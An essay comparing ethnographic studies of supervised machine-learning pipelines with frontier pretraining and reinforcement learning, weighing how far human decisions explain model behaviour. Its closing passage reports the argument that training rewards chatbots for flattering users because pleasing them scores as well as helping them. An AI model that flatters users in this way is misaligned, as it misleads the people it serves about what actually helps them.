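# Do findings from ethnographies of supervised machine learning carry over to frontier pretraining and reinforcement learning?

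## How does a supervised pipeline differ from the training of a frontier model?

Ethnography is research by long, close observation of people, usually with the researcher present among them. Anthropologists began using it in the early twentieth century to study other cultures, and sociologists and others later adopted it. Forsythe (1999), in *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, dated the use of ethnographic methods in software design and evaluation to the 1970s. More recently, ethnographers have observed the people who build machine learning systems, meaning software that learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

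Ethnography suits engineering work because the written record leaves so much out. A manual lists the steps in order, and a paper reports the method that worked. Hardly anyone writes down the dataset the team gave up on, or the meeting that turned a manager's vague goal into a number. Interviews recover some of this, but engineers also tidy up their accounts in conversation, and a word like "teamwork" can mean quite different habits in two offices. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months inside one company. One of them worked there as a data scientist, on a team of eight to eleven people, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. A study this detailed takes months, covers only one company or a handful, and depends on a company letting the researcher in.

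### A supervised pipeline: sorting car-loan leads

In supervised learning, a team gives the model examples that already have answers attached. Each example is an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and training adjusts the model $f$ until its predictions come as close as possible to the labels:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. The supervised pipeline is the whole sequence of work around that formula: defining the problem, collecting and labelling data, and training, testing and deploying the model.

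One of the projects that Passi and Barocas followed was at a company they call CarCorp, which collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers as "leads". The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. A model cannot predict "quality" until somebody defines it, so the first decision was the target, the thing to predict. Some on the business side thought quality depended on the person's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining it as whether the dealer would lend to the person.

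The team next had to choose a data source. The obvious choice was a record of which leads dealers had approved in the past, but few dealers shared this with CarCorp, and the data scientists judged that there was too little of it. The team used credit scores instead. It had these for about 100,000 leads, a tenth of the total, and only as ranges such as 476–525. Some affiliates had collected such ranges from the applicants themselves, and other companies had sold them to CarCorp.

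The team based its label on the business analysts' belief that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely. It sorted leads into two classes, above 500 and below 500, and the model had to predict the class of everyone whose score was missing. A person with a score of 480 now counted as a bad lead, whereas the earlier plan might still have sent them to whichever dealer was most likely to lend to them.

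The last decision is usually which errors to accept. Most classifiers output a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the system acts. CarCorp would have sold dealers more useless leads if it had set the cut-off low, and dropped people who could have got a loan if it had set it high. The company halted the project before that point because too many leads fell in the range that straddled 500 and the models did little better than a coin flip. In medicine, data scientists and clinicians often choose the cut-off together. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes them picking the level of predicted risk at which a patient should enter a care program.

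Once the labels exist, the team treats them as ground truth and uses them to both train and test the model. Passi and Barocas point out that if the same process produced the training and test labels, a model that reproduces a labelling mistake gets credit for a correct answer, and nobody can detect the mistake from the test scores.

### The training of a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies disclose what goes into their models more readily than how they put it together. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of a comparable process in *Olmo 3*. They released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of language models built at the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 is small by frontier standards, so its numbers help show what kind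 of work people do at each stage but are a poor guide to the scale of that work at a frontier lab.

**Pretraining.** The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model, with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives a high probability to whatever token actually came next. Nobody has to label anything, because the document contains its own answers. As the survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) notes, any unlabelled text will do. What people supply is the choice of text: which sources to use, what to filter out and how much of each kind to include. For Olmo 3 that meant about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other material. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without sleep would need some 45,000 years to get through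 it. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Some came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, some from OpenAI's own crawler, and some from earlier GPT models.

The result is a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that turns it into one.

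**Supervised fine-tuning.** The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of worked examples, each a request followed by a good response. This stage most resembles the CarCorp project, because a person can read an example and say that it shows what the model should do. Traditionally people wrote the responses, and OpenAI reports that experienced professionals still create data based on real office work for its models. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues took most of the responses from other companies' models, chiefly QwQ-32B from Alibaba and R1 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The team chose the requests and the models to imitate, and wrote filters, including one that removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. The final set for the larger model had about 2.25 million examples, of which 290 came from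 prompts about the model's own identity.

**Preference training.** The model now learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other, instead of single good responses. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model and trains on the pairs themselves. In both methods people are supposed to supply the comparisons, and Anthropic hires crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.

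To train Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took two responses to each of 200,000 requests, one from Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and one from the smallest model in the same family, with 0.6 billion. They marked the larger model's response as the better one without anyone comparing the two, so the only human judgment in the pairs was a rule about which model to trust. They used this method because training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the large model's responses had made its performance worse, whereas pairing the same kind of responses with bad ones improved it.

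**Outcome-based reinforcement learning.** In the last stage the model attempts tasks and training rewards it for the result. The setting in which it works, including the actions open to it, is the environment. Each recorded attempt is a rollout, and a program or another model, the verifier, scores it. Leaving out refinements, the aim is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

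where $x$ is a task from the collection $D$, $y$ is the attempt and $r$ is the score. In the CarCorp formula $y$ was a label that people had settled on in advance. In this one the model $\pi_\theta$ produces $y$, and people supply only $D$ and $r$.

For Olmo 3's reasoning model, $D$ held about 105,000 tasks. On a math problem, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 or 0. On a coding problem, it ran tests. Open-ended conversation had no right answer to check, so another language model gave a grade between 0 and 1. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For a math problem, the human contribution to the training signal was the question, the reference answer and the checking program. The model produced the thousands of tokens of working, and the only feedback on them was whether the final answer matched.

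Real recipes are messier than this order suggests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek made R1 with a little fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the resulting model's best outputs, then more reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight post-training stages, puts human-feedback training last, for qualities that no strict verifier can check. The alternation in DeepSeek's recipe matters a little for the comparison with supervised pipelines, because fine-tuning is the stage that looks most like labelling, yet the "worked examples" in its second round were the model's own successful attempts and not written by people.

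### Distal choices

At CarCorp, people specified the outputs they wanted with a rule that applied to each lead separately, and they could see its effect before training. If the analysts had moved the cutoff from 500 to 550, they could have listed the leads whose labels had changed, leaving aside the ranges that straddled the new cutoff.

Before reinforcement learning on the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues removed every task that the starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, since it had little left to learn from those. If they had set the threshold at 50%, they could have listed the additional tasks to be removed. But they would have had to train the model again to find out which of the finished model's answers would change, or whether it would become terser or better at geometry.

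This kind of decision is a distal choice, meaning that it affects a model's behavior only through a long learning process that the person making it does not direct step by step. Most of what people supply to a frontier model takes the form of distal choices. They choose text sources, tasks and scoring rules, and the behavior emerges from the optimization that follows.

The effect of a distal choice can depend heavily on the other choices around it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show this with a toy task. They rewarded language models for producing one particular film quote and gave nothing for a near miss. A model that already produced the quote about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The designers had the same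 goal and wrote the same reward in both cases, but the outcome depended on the state in which earlier training had left each model. When the researchers gave partial credit for getting closer to the quote, reinforcement learning could teach even behavior that a model had almost never shown before. The designers' choices therefore clearly mattered, but nobody could have predicted the result from the reward alone, even in a setting far simpler than a frontier training run.

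The two kinds of training differ in the degree to which people specify the system's behavior. At CarCorp, a lead could fall into one of two classes, and people had defined both. A frontier model can produce an essay, a proof or hours of actions on somebody's computer, and for nearly all of these, nobody wrote down the output they wanted. But a loan classifier also learns by optimization, and nobody at CarCorp would have set its internal numbers by hand or known in advance every mistake it would make. Frontier training also still includes some outputs that people wrote, such as reference answers to math problems and demonstrations by professionals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as "highly labour-intensive", though synthetic data is making it less so.

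Ethnographers who watched people build supervised systems found them making decisions at every step, and the anthropologist Nick Seaver endorsed the phrase "human all the way down" for such systems. It is hard to tell whether that finding carries over to frontier models, whose developers mostly make choices far removed from the model's behavior. The behavior could depend entirely on those choices even if nobody, including the developers, could say which choice produced which behavior. Almost no ethnographer has yet spent months inside a frontier lab watching people make these choices.

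## What did ethnographers find when they watched supervised systems being built?

The existing fieldwork comes from university labs and companies that use machine learning but are not known for it. Its questions date from a time when many AI systems did not learn from data.

### Rules taken from experts

In the 1980s, the most prominent AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a narrow problem such as diagnosing infections. "Knowledge engineers" got the rules by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into code. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied these engineers. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, written at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) attributed some of the problems in the interviews to poor technique and others to how the engineers thought about the task.

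By 1993, after long fieldwork among people who built expert systems, Forsythe was writing about the engineers' own work. She reported that they systematically left parts out when they described it. She connected these omissions to a failure the engineers knew well, in which an expert system could do fine within its specialty and then "fall off the knowledge cliff" on a case just outside it. The engineers considered this a technical fault, but Forsythe thought their tacit assumptions were part of the cause. An engineer with a narrow idea of what counts as work will probably ask an expert narrow questions, and the finished system will lack what the engineer didn't ask about.

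In the essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us*, Forsythe repeatedly examined what designers assume about users and about knowledge when they build software. An ethnographer can look for these assumptions in an expert system's rules, because people wrote each rule by hand. Once systems began to learn from examples, designers' assumptions had to enter some other way, and the examples were the obvious place to look for them.

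### Making the right answers

Jaton's *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017) draws on fieldwork from November 2013 to December 2015 in a computational photography lab at a European technical institute, where he joined in projects, seminars and social events. The article follows two doctoral students and a postdoc who spent the first eight months of that period working on a new algorithm for saliency detection (finding the part of a picture that first catches the eye). Jaton recorded their weekly meetings in the lab's cafeteria.

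People rarely disagree about where a face is, so it is easy to make a ground truth for face detection. What catches the eye varies from person to person. For years nobody had a set of right answers for ordinary photographs, and so nobody could show that one saliency algorithm beat another. In 2007 a team led by Liu got around this by changing the question. Instead of asking what attracts attention in a picture, they asked which single object does. Then they made the answers:

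1. They collected 130,099 photographs from internet forums and search engines, and kept the 20,840 that in their view contained only one salient object.
2. Three workers drew a rectangle around that object in each picture. The team kept a picture only if the three rectangles had about 80% of their pixels in common, which left around 13,000.
3. The team picked 5,000 of these at random and had nine other workers draw rectangles on them. The average of the nine became the correct answer.

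By the end of the second step, the team had discarded nine in ten of the original photographs because they seemed to show more than one interesting thing or because people disagreed about them. The team tested its algorithm on 4,000 of the remaining photographs, so an algorithm could get an excellent score without processing a picture of a crowded street.

Jaton took this history from Liu's published paper, but he watched a later team run into the same need himself. The three researchers in the cafeteria wanted to take saliency detection in a new direction, so they first had to build a new set of right answers. A major European conference rejected their paper, and their ground truth did not become a standard, at least not then.

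Jaton concluded that the problem an algorithm solves does not exist in finished form when a project starts. The team creates it by choosing the inputs and the outputs that will count as correct, and the algorithm then learns to recover those outputs. He calls this work ground-truthing, the computer scientists' own term. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he reports spending a total of 30 months with AI teams and extends the argument to generative AI. The study behind his later book lasted four years, according to the University of Lausanne's *Parution du livre de Florian Jaton*. He also writes in the essay that ground-truth datasets bear the "sociocultural fingerprints" of the teams that made them. The saliency case supports this only in part. Liu's team clearly decided what its algorithm would learn, but their culture is harder to see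 in the result, since any group that needed a measurable target might have thrown out the ambiguous pictures.

Interviews suggest that the imaging lab was not unusual. Muller and colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals and sorted how they work with data into five approaches, according to how much the worker intervenes: data as given, captured, curated, designed and created. The interviewees described getting an intuitive feel for their data and actively shaping it. The researchers did not watch them work, so the interviews may understate how much shaping goes on if the interviewees left out as much as Forsythe's engineers did.

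Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, a sociology dissertation from Lund University, followed a much larger ground-truthing effort for 14 months. Researchers at a big technology company and at universities in several countries were building a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models, from first-person video that participants recorded with wearable cameras as they went about their day. The consortium had to agree on what counts as a daily activity, how to record one, how annotators should describe it and how to score a model on it. Written standards were not enough, and people had to keep working to get everyone to apply them in the same way. Because the work was spread across many places, Engdahl relied on interviews, online meetings, a discussion forum and the project's code repository.

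### Deciding that a model is good enough

In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) describe how people judged models once they were built at a company they call DeepNetwork. Passi and Barocas evidently drew on the same fieldwork, which Passi did with the company's data science team in 2017, so the two papers are better counted as one case.

One DeepNetwork project tried to predict which customers of a marketing subsidiary would cancel. About 20% of the customers flagged by one of the team's two models really cancelled, and about 30% of those flagged by the other. A business analyst at the subsidiary had expected 80% or 90%. The scores never improved, but the data scientists grew happier with them. They argued that nobody can predict that a customer's boss will order a cancellation, and that a few correct warnings were better than none. A model can indeed be useful when only 30%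 of its warnings are right, if cancellations are rare, because flagging customers at random would be right only as often as customers cancel. The team also began giving the business side a list of customers ranked by risk instead of a yes or no for each one, and the team's director said openly that this drew attention away from the 30%.

The business analysts called the results useful within minutes of seeing them. Nobody in the meeting checked an individual account, and the performance figures were mentioned once in an hour. A list of the factors that counted most in the model's predictions persuaded the analysts, because it largely matched what they already believed. On another project, business staff called a model a failure because it matched their beliefs completely and so told them nothing new.

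People also disagreed about which mistakes mattered. The subsidiary's technology chief wanted to catch every customer who was about to leave and would accept false alarms at first, but the data scientists tuned their models to avoid them.

The other project is the car-loan project from the previous section, under a different pseudonym. Passi and Jackson add that a data scientist called Max noticed that more than 50,000 applicants for these loans earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed that people on such salaries have good credit, so he took this for an error in the data and wanted to fix it. Two senior managers told him to leave it alone, and one pointed out that well-paid people also run up debts and go bankrupt. Max later deleted every lead in the credit-score range that straddled 500, which got his model to the point where 76% of the leads it placed above 500 belonged there. That deletion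 probably explains most of the gap between the 76% and the near-chance results that Passi and Barocas reported.

The business team still did not trust the model enough to run a pilot. Max had used a neural network and could not explain how it reached a particular decision, and he did not think it important to do so. The director admitted in an interview that he could describe an algorithm in general terms but could not tell a client why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. Human decisions were visible throughout the site, but the people who made them could not trace an individual output back to its causes.

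Passi and Jackson conclude that people decide together whether to trust a model, and not by its score alone. Their evidence is unusually direct because their field notes recorded people's remarks the same day. But it mostly shows how a company comes to accept a model, and only partly why the model behaves as it does.

At the music recommendation company that Seaver calls Whisper, the first test of a change was whether an engineer liked the sound of it. Brad was an engineer on the six-person "radio" team, which built algorithms that turn a song or an artist into an endless playlist. He would adjust how much weight the system gave to features such as popularity or tempo, put in some songs and listen. If he liked the result, a teammate listened, and then the rest of the team and their product manager. A setting they all liked went to the whole company and to small groups of users, then to everybody.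 If the test users listened less, the manager could withdraw the setting.

Seaver relies on this scene to support his general thesis that there are human decisions behind every algorithmic one, but his account of the tuning comes largely from what Brad told him. Whisper is also the least like supervised learning of the cases here. Brad set the weights by hand and could hear what each change did, whereas a model trained on labels gets its weights from training.

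### Taking the experts out and letting them back in

Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, spent two years following a team that built a hiring system for a large international organization. The developers wanted hiring experts "out the loop" because they expected an algorithm to find the truth about candidates in the data. They ended up alternating between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, until the two groups settled on a practice that combined machine learning with expert judgment. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* attributes this to mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made both groups reconsider how they produced their own knowledge.

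*Hiring Algorithms*, an earlier paper by Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), gives more detail on what was probably the same project. A consumer goods company, "MultiCo", received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee positions. It bought a system from a vendor that promised to remove bias. Applicants played short games that measured traits such as assertiveness, and the algorithm scored how closely each applicant matched the company's top performers.

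To define a top performer, the HR team picked 40 employees with high appraisal scores. An appraisal is usually a manager's opinion, so the system relied on managers' judgment from the start, even though it was bought to avoid their biases. In the pilot, human assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR team took this as evidence that the assessors were biased. They may have been, but 40 people is a small sample for defining the ideal recruit.

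The HR team kept people involved at every step. Recruiters made the rejections themselves, using a fixed threshold for the algorithm's score. They did not yet consider its ratings of video interviews reliable, so they ignored them. The data scientists blamed the users when, after the launch, recruiters began to depart from the threshold, managers overruled the system's assessments and some candidates gamed it.

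Van den Broek and colleagues observed 726 hours of this work, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 32 formal interviews. They observed from October 2018 to April 2019, after the system had gone live in the summer of 2018. They saw how people used the algorithm and argued about it, but their account of the pilot and of how the company chose its top performers must rest on interviews and documents. Van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, later drew on three years of fieldwork at a hiring-software vendor and its main client, and concluded that as long as people use such a system, they keep renegotiating what it is for.

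### Models that arrive already trained

In all these cases except Whisper, a team chose or made a target and trained a model to match it. Two of the three studies in Engdahl's dissertation show academic labs moving away from this approach.

Engdahl spent a month inside a leading computer vision lab in North America and followed its papers, code and talks for about a year. Much of the work there was joining existing components together, which Engdahl calls "pipeline welding". One project aimed to predict how people dance. The researchers automatically collected online videos of couples dancing and used software to estimate three-dimensional body positions from the flat images. A neural network then compressed the movements into a vocabulary of numbered pieces of motion, called tokens. Finally, the researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict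 the next token in a sequence.

One researcher called the estimated positions a "pseudo ground truth" because software had produced them and they were known to be imperfect. People still picked the videos and the components, but, unlike with Liu's rectangles, nobody had looked at each dance and supplied the right answer. The last step has the same form as language model pretraining.

The researchers could not read what their models had learned. One said of the weights, "It's just values". They plotted the error during training, looked at output images and speculated in meetings about the strange ones. They wanted to understand enough to decide what to change next, and they often proceeded without a full explanation. Some of them also wanted to build fewer of their own assumptions into their models, and cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that models generalize better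 when they rely on large amounts of data rather than hand-crafted knowledge. Engdahl calls this "delegated construction", in which researchers set the conditions under which a model learns instead of programming its behavior directly.

Another project at the lab depended on a model that somebody else had trained. The team wanted users to be able to type "find the red chair" and have the chair light up in a three-dimensional scene. They used CLIP, an existing model that matches images with text. When they ran it, they found that it summarized a whole image and missed the individual objects in it, and that its description of the same table changed with the zoom level. They got around this by running CLIP at several scales at once, a fix that one of them called "brute force".

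The third study covers three labs that adapted pretrained models for their own purposes. Two labs in Sweden worked on bird analysis and radiation therapy, and one in the United States worked on detecting cars. Engdahl found that adaptation depended on the available infrastructure and regulation as well as on technique, and that it did not proceed in a straight line. When something unforeseen came up, researchers drew on their credibility and contacts to keep going. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, meetings and conference presentations, and Engdahl did not make a long stay at any of the labs. Even during a long stay, an ethnographer there could have watched only the last round of decisions, a limit Jaton did not face, because people at another organization had already chosen the data and the training objective.

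### Where the studies place agency

All of these researchers found that people decided what the problem was and which data to trust, often for reasons not found in machine learning textbooks. The researchers disagree about how much of the result to credit to those people.

Seaver attributes nearly all of how a system turns out to the people who build it. Jaton treats the dataset as decisive, because people use it to define the outputs that the algorithm then retrieves. Passi and Jackson credit people across a company, including analysts and managers who never touch the code. In the hiring study, the technology has a slightly larger role, because working with it led people to change their minds about their own expertise.

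Engdahl goes furthest in the other direction. The dissertation keeps people at the center but treats models, datasets and computing hardware as active, meaning that they resist what researchers try to do and so change what happens next. Engdahl also objects to reducing an object's effects to the stored-up actions of the people who made it. CLIP's trouble with individual objects fits this view well. Sociologists were making the same argument about microbes and door-closers decades ago, and Engdahl's position owes at least as much to that tradition as to anything new about neural networks.

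Fieldwork alone is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because ethnographers can rarely rerun a project with one decision changed. They can document that Max deleted the leads around 500 and that the business team was unimpressed, but they have to infer how the finished model would have treated a particular applicant if he had kept them. That inference is fairly safe when a decision directly changed the labels, and weaker for a more remote choice, such as which components to join together.

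### Why the decisions were easy to see

The teams were small enough for one researcher to get to know everybody and sit in on the meetings that mattered. The saliency project had three people, the radio team at Whisper had six, and DeepNetwork's team had only a few more. Passi became so much a part of the team that colleagues were surprised when he asked basic questions about their work, since he obviously knew the answers.

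The labels were explicit. An ethnographer can point to a rectangle on a photograph, a credit score of 500 or a list of 40 top performers, and ask people to justify it.

Developers got feedback quickly. Brad heard the effect of a new setting as soon as he played a few songs. In the car-loan project, the team was still trying to match applicants with dealers on May 31, but by June 13 it was sorting credit scores instead. An observer who spent only those two weeks at the company would have seen the problem change.

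People could also change these products in days or less, often without retraining anything. Whisper's manager could withdraw a playlist setting when test users listened less, and MultiCo's recruiters could depart from the rejection threshold whenever they chose. Each change gave people a reason to say out loud what they wanted from the system.

Engdahl's sites had fewer of these advantages, with a consortium spread over several countries and models that came from elsewhere. Even at DeepNetwork, being there in person helped a great deal, because the company documented its code carefully but kept much less of a record of how its data scientists cleaned data or chose between models. Passi and Jackson tried to get the company to start recording those decisions.

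## What does "human all the way down" claim?

Seaver describes the radio team at Whisper in a 2018 essay on what an anthropology of algorithms should do. He was mostly arguing with scholarly critics of algorithms, who he thought wrote about them as a cold foreign force invading human life. This framing left anthropologists defending whatever computers supposedly lack, and drew attention away from the people who work on the systems.

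Seaver argues that anyone who closely examines an algorithm's decision will find many human decisions behind it. Somebody decided what error rate was acceptable, which data source to use and what a good recommendation is. He is answering the objection that a playlist an engineer tunes by ear may be full of human choices, but machine learning could be different because the software learns from data and in a sense programs itself. He concludes that there is "no such thing as an algorithmic decision", only ways of seeing decisions as algorithmic.

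Some systems do run for long stretches with nobody watching. Seaver advises anyone who cannot see a human in the loop to look for "a bigger loop". A recommender may pick songs all night without anyone's approval, but people will look at the listening figures later and adjust it. He also denies that algorithms have any "wicked autonomy". He grants that they can surprise people and be hard to control, but says they run only as long as the people who can change them or switch them off allow it.

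Seaver credits the phrase "human all the way down" to a former head of recommendation at Spotify. The original remark, by Matt Ogle, who ran the Discover Weekly playlist, appears in Business Insider India's *How Spotify is getting so good at picking the right music* (2015). Ogle said that an algorithm chose the songs, but that the playlist was still "humans all the way down" because every track was there because other people had liked it. He meant listeners, whose own playlists supply the data, whereas Seaver mainly means the employees who build and tune the system. A model trained on the web is almost automatically human in Ogle's sense, since people wrote most of the text, but somebody who posted on a forum in 2011 was not making a decision about a language model, as the people in Seaver's sense would be.

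### Five claims in one phrase

Seaver's essay runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

- Presence: people make decisions at every stage of building the system.
- Dependence: had those decisions been different, the system's behavior would have been different.
- Specificity: an observer can match particular behaviors to particular decisions and to the views of those who made them.
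- Correction: people can find and change a behavior once they notice it.
- No remainder: once somebody has listed the human decisions, nothing about the behavior is left that only the system itself could explain.

Seaver plainly asserts presence and dependence. He comes close to asserting specificity when he writes that we can readily see how engineers' common sense, and what they do and don't anticipate, affects how a system works. His remark about running at people's pleasure is a claim about correction. "All the way down" most naturally means that there is no remainder, but that fits badly with his admission that algorithms can produce unanticipated results. A milder reading, which few engineers would object to, is that he is advising researchers on method, because they will miss part of the explanation if they leave the people out.

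Each of these claims can be true without the next being true. A team might agonize over a decision between two datasets that would have produced the same behavior. People can often suppress a behavior without knowing where it came from, and they can know exactly where it came from but be unable to afford the retraining.

### What the Google Photos case supports

Apart from Whisper, Seaver's main example is a scandal at Google. In June 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had tagged pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". More than 80 pictures had the tag, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021). Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Within hours a Google manager, Yonatan Zunger, asked for access to his data, and by the next day the tag was gone. Seaver argues that the system changed overnight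 only because people decided to change it, so nobody can make sense of the episode while treating the algorithm as external to human culture.

He is right about the change, but he says in his own footnote that Google's engineers had simply blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked then, but they failed too by the time of The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The reporters also showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image search tool. It did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas,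 which suggests that the software could recognize one and that Google had stopped it from using the word.

The case clearly supports the presence claim. It also supports the dependence claim for the decision to block the label, since anyone could compare the app before and after. For the training data, the only evidence is testimony. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had used too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its launch. Both statements fit Seaver's point that it matters who is on the team. The shortage of photos could explain why the network made the mistake. More testers would not have stopped the network from making it, but they would probably have caught it before the public saw it.

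The evidence for specificity is weaker. Zunger later wrote that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races, and he said that the system used to tag people of all races as dogs. He pointed instead to poor handling of skin tones and lighting, and to standards for a good photograph that favor white faces. The insiders therefore disagree about the cause, and nobody outside Google can retrain the network with more photos to settle it. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* covers similar mistakes and concludes that nobody can identify their precise causes without an independent audit.

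Whether the case supports the correction claim depends on whether the behavior in question is the offensive tag or the underlying misclassification. Google removed the tag in a day, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it ever fixed the misclassification. The company says it has diversified its image datasets, and in 2023 Google Research described upgrades to Photos search, including layers that keep one mistake from causing others. But Google had still not restored the label, so users could not check. A spokesman said the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. Years after the scandal, an internal test showed Google's Nest security camera mistaking some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the problem before release.

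This case counts most against the no-remainder claim. Explaining why the network matched these faces to gorillas, rather than to dogs or to nothing, requires knowing what it had learned about faces and gorillas. A complete list of the decisions made at Google would not include that.

### How a necessary cause can explain very little

One influential view of causation, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, is that X causes Y if an intervention that changed X and left Y's other causes alone would change Y. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, so the dependence claim can be true of a model that is too expensive to train twice. But it must be clear what the intervention would be. "The team's culture caused the mislabelling" is hard to assess as it stands, because hiring different engineers, adding photographs and testing for longer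 are different interventions and might have different results.

One event can clearly depend on another and still be poorly explained by it. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, imagines Suzy breaking a bottle with a rock. The same throw would have broken the bottle a minute later or ten feet to the right. In a second case, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She does, and his rock breaks the bottle. The breakage depends on the scratch, but "the bottle broke because Suzy scratched her nose" would be a baffling explanation. The connection disappears without Billy and his promise. Woodward calls such a causal relationship sensitive, and in later work on biology he calls the opposite quality stability. A sensitive relationship is easier to understand when it is broken into links that are each more stable, such as Billy's promise and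 the flight of the rock.

In the later work Woodward also discusses specificity, which in one of its senses is how finely a cause controls its effect. A dimmer can set a lamp to many levels, whereas a switch can only turn it on or off. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, takes up Woodward's suggestion that specificity helps with a puzzle about biological development. A single protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, yet biologists say that it merely "permits" the process rather than instructs it. A lab's decision to start a training run is permissive in much the same way. Every output of the finished model depends on that decision, but the decision doesn't explain why the model produces one output rather than another.

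A toy example, with invented numbers, shows the difference between a decision that explains its effects and one that doesn't. A bank trains a model to predict each applicant's risk of default, $s_i$, and approves everyone whose risk is at most 10%. Of 1,000 applicants, 700 fall at or below 10%, 60 fall above 10% but no higher than 12%, and 240 are higher still. A manager then raises the threshold to 12%. The applicants whose result changes are

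$$\{\, i : 0.10 < s_i \le 0.12 \,\},$$

which is 60 people, all of whom go from refused to approved. Anyone with the scores could have printed their names beforehand. The manager's reason, that the extra customers are worth a few more defaults, applies to every one of them.

Now the bank sets the threshold back to 10% and retrains the model on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The new model is exactly as accurate as the old one and approves 698 people, but 80 applicants get a different answer. Of these, 41 lose their approval and 39 gain it. Nobody could have named those 80 without training the second model. Each of their results depended on the seed, but the engineer who changed it from 1 to 2 had no view about any of these applicants. If the training data had contained a few more examples,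 the same change might have changed the answers for a different 80.

It is tempting to say that the seed is simply an unspecific cause, but that isn't quite right. Philosophers have proposed measuring specificity as the information that the setting of a cause $C$ carries about its effect $E$:

$$I(C;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and $E$ is the whole list of 1,000 decisions. If the manager picks among four equally likely thresholds and each gives a different list, the choice carries 2 bits. If the engineer picks among 1,024 equally likely seeds and each gives a different list, the choice carries 10 bits. By this measure, the seed controls the outcome more finely than the threshold does. But the connection between seed and list isn't stable, so nobody can learn which seed leads to which list except by trying it. The specificity claim therefore requires both fine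 control and a connection stable enough that somebody could have made the decision in order to produce its effect.

CarCorp's cutoff of 500 was a threshold of this kind. The distal choices in frontier training, such as which tasks to filter out before reinforcement learning, probably lie somewhere between the threshold and the seed. How close they come to either is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by kind of choice.

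### Grown or made?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasize how little control developers have. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that developers play a role like that of natural selection. Squirrels with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread without any squirrel having to understand winter. Similarly, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, whether or not the programmer wanted it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why chatbots flatter people. Training often rewarded flattery, and the data fit "do what makes the user say it helped" just as well as "do what helps the user".

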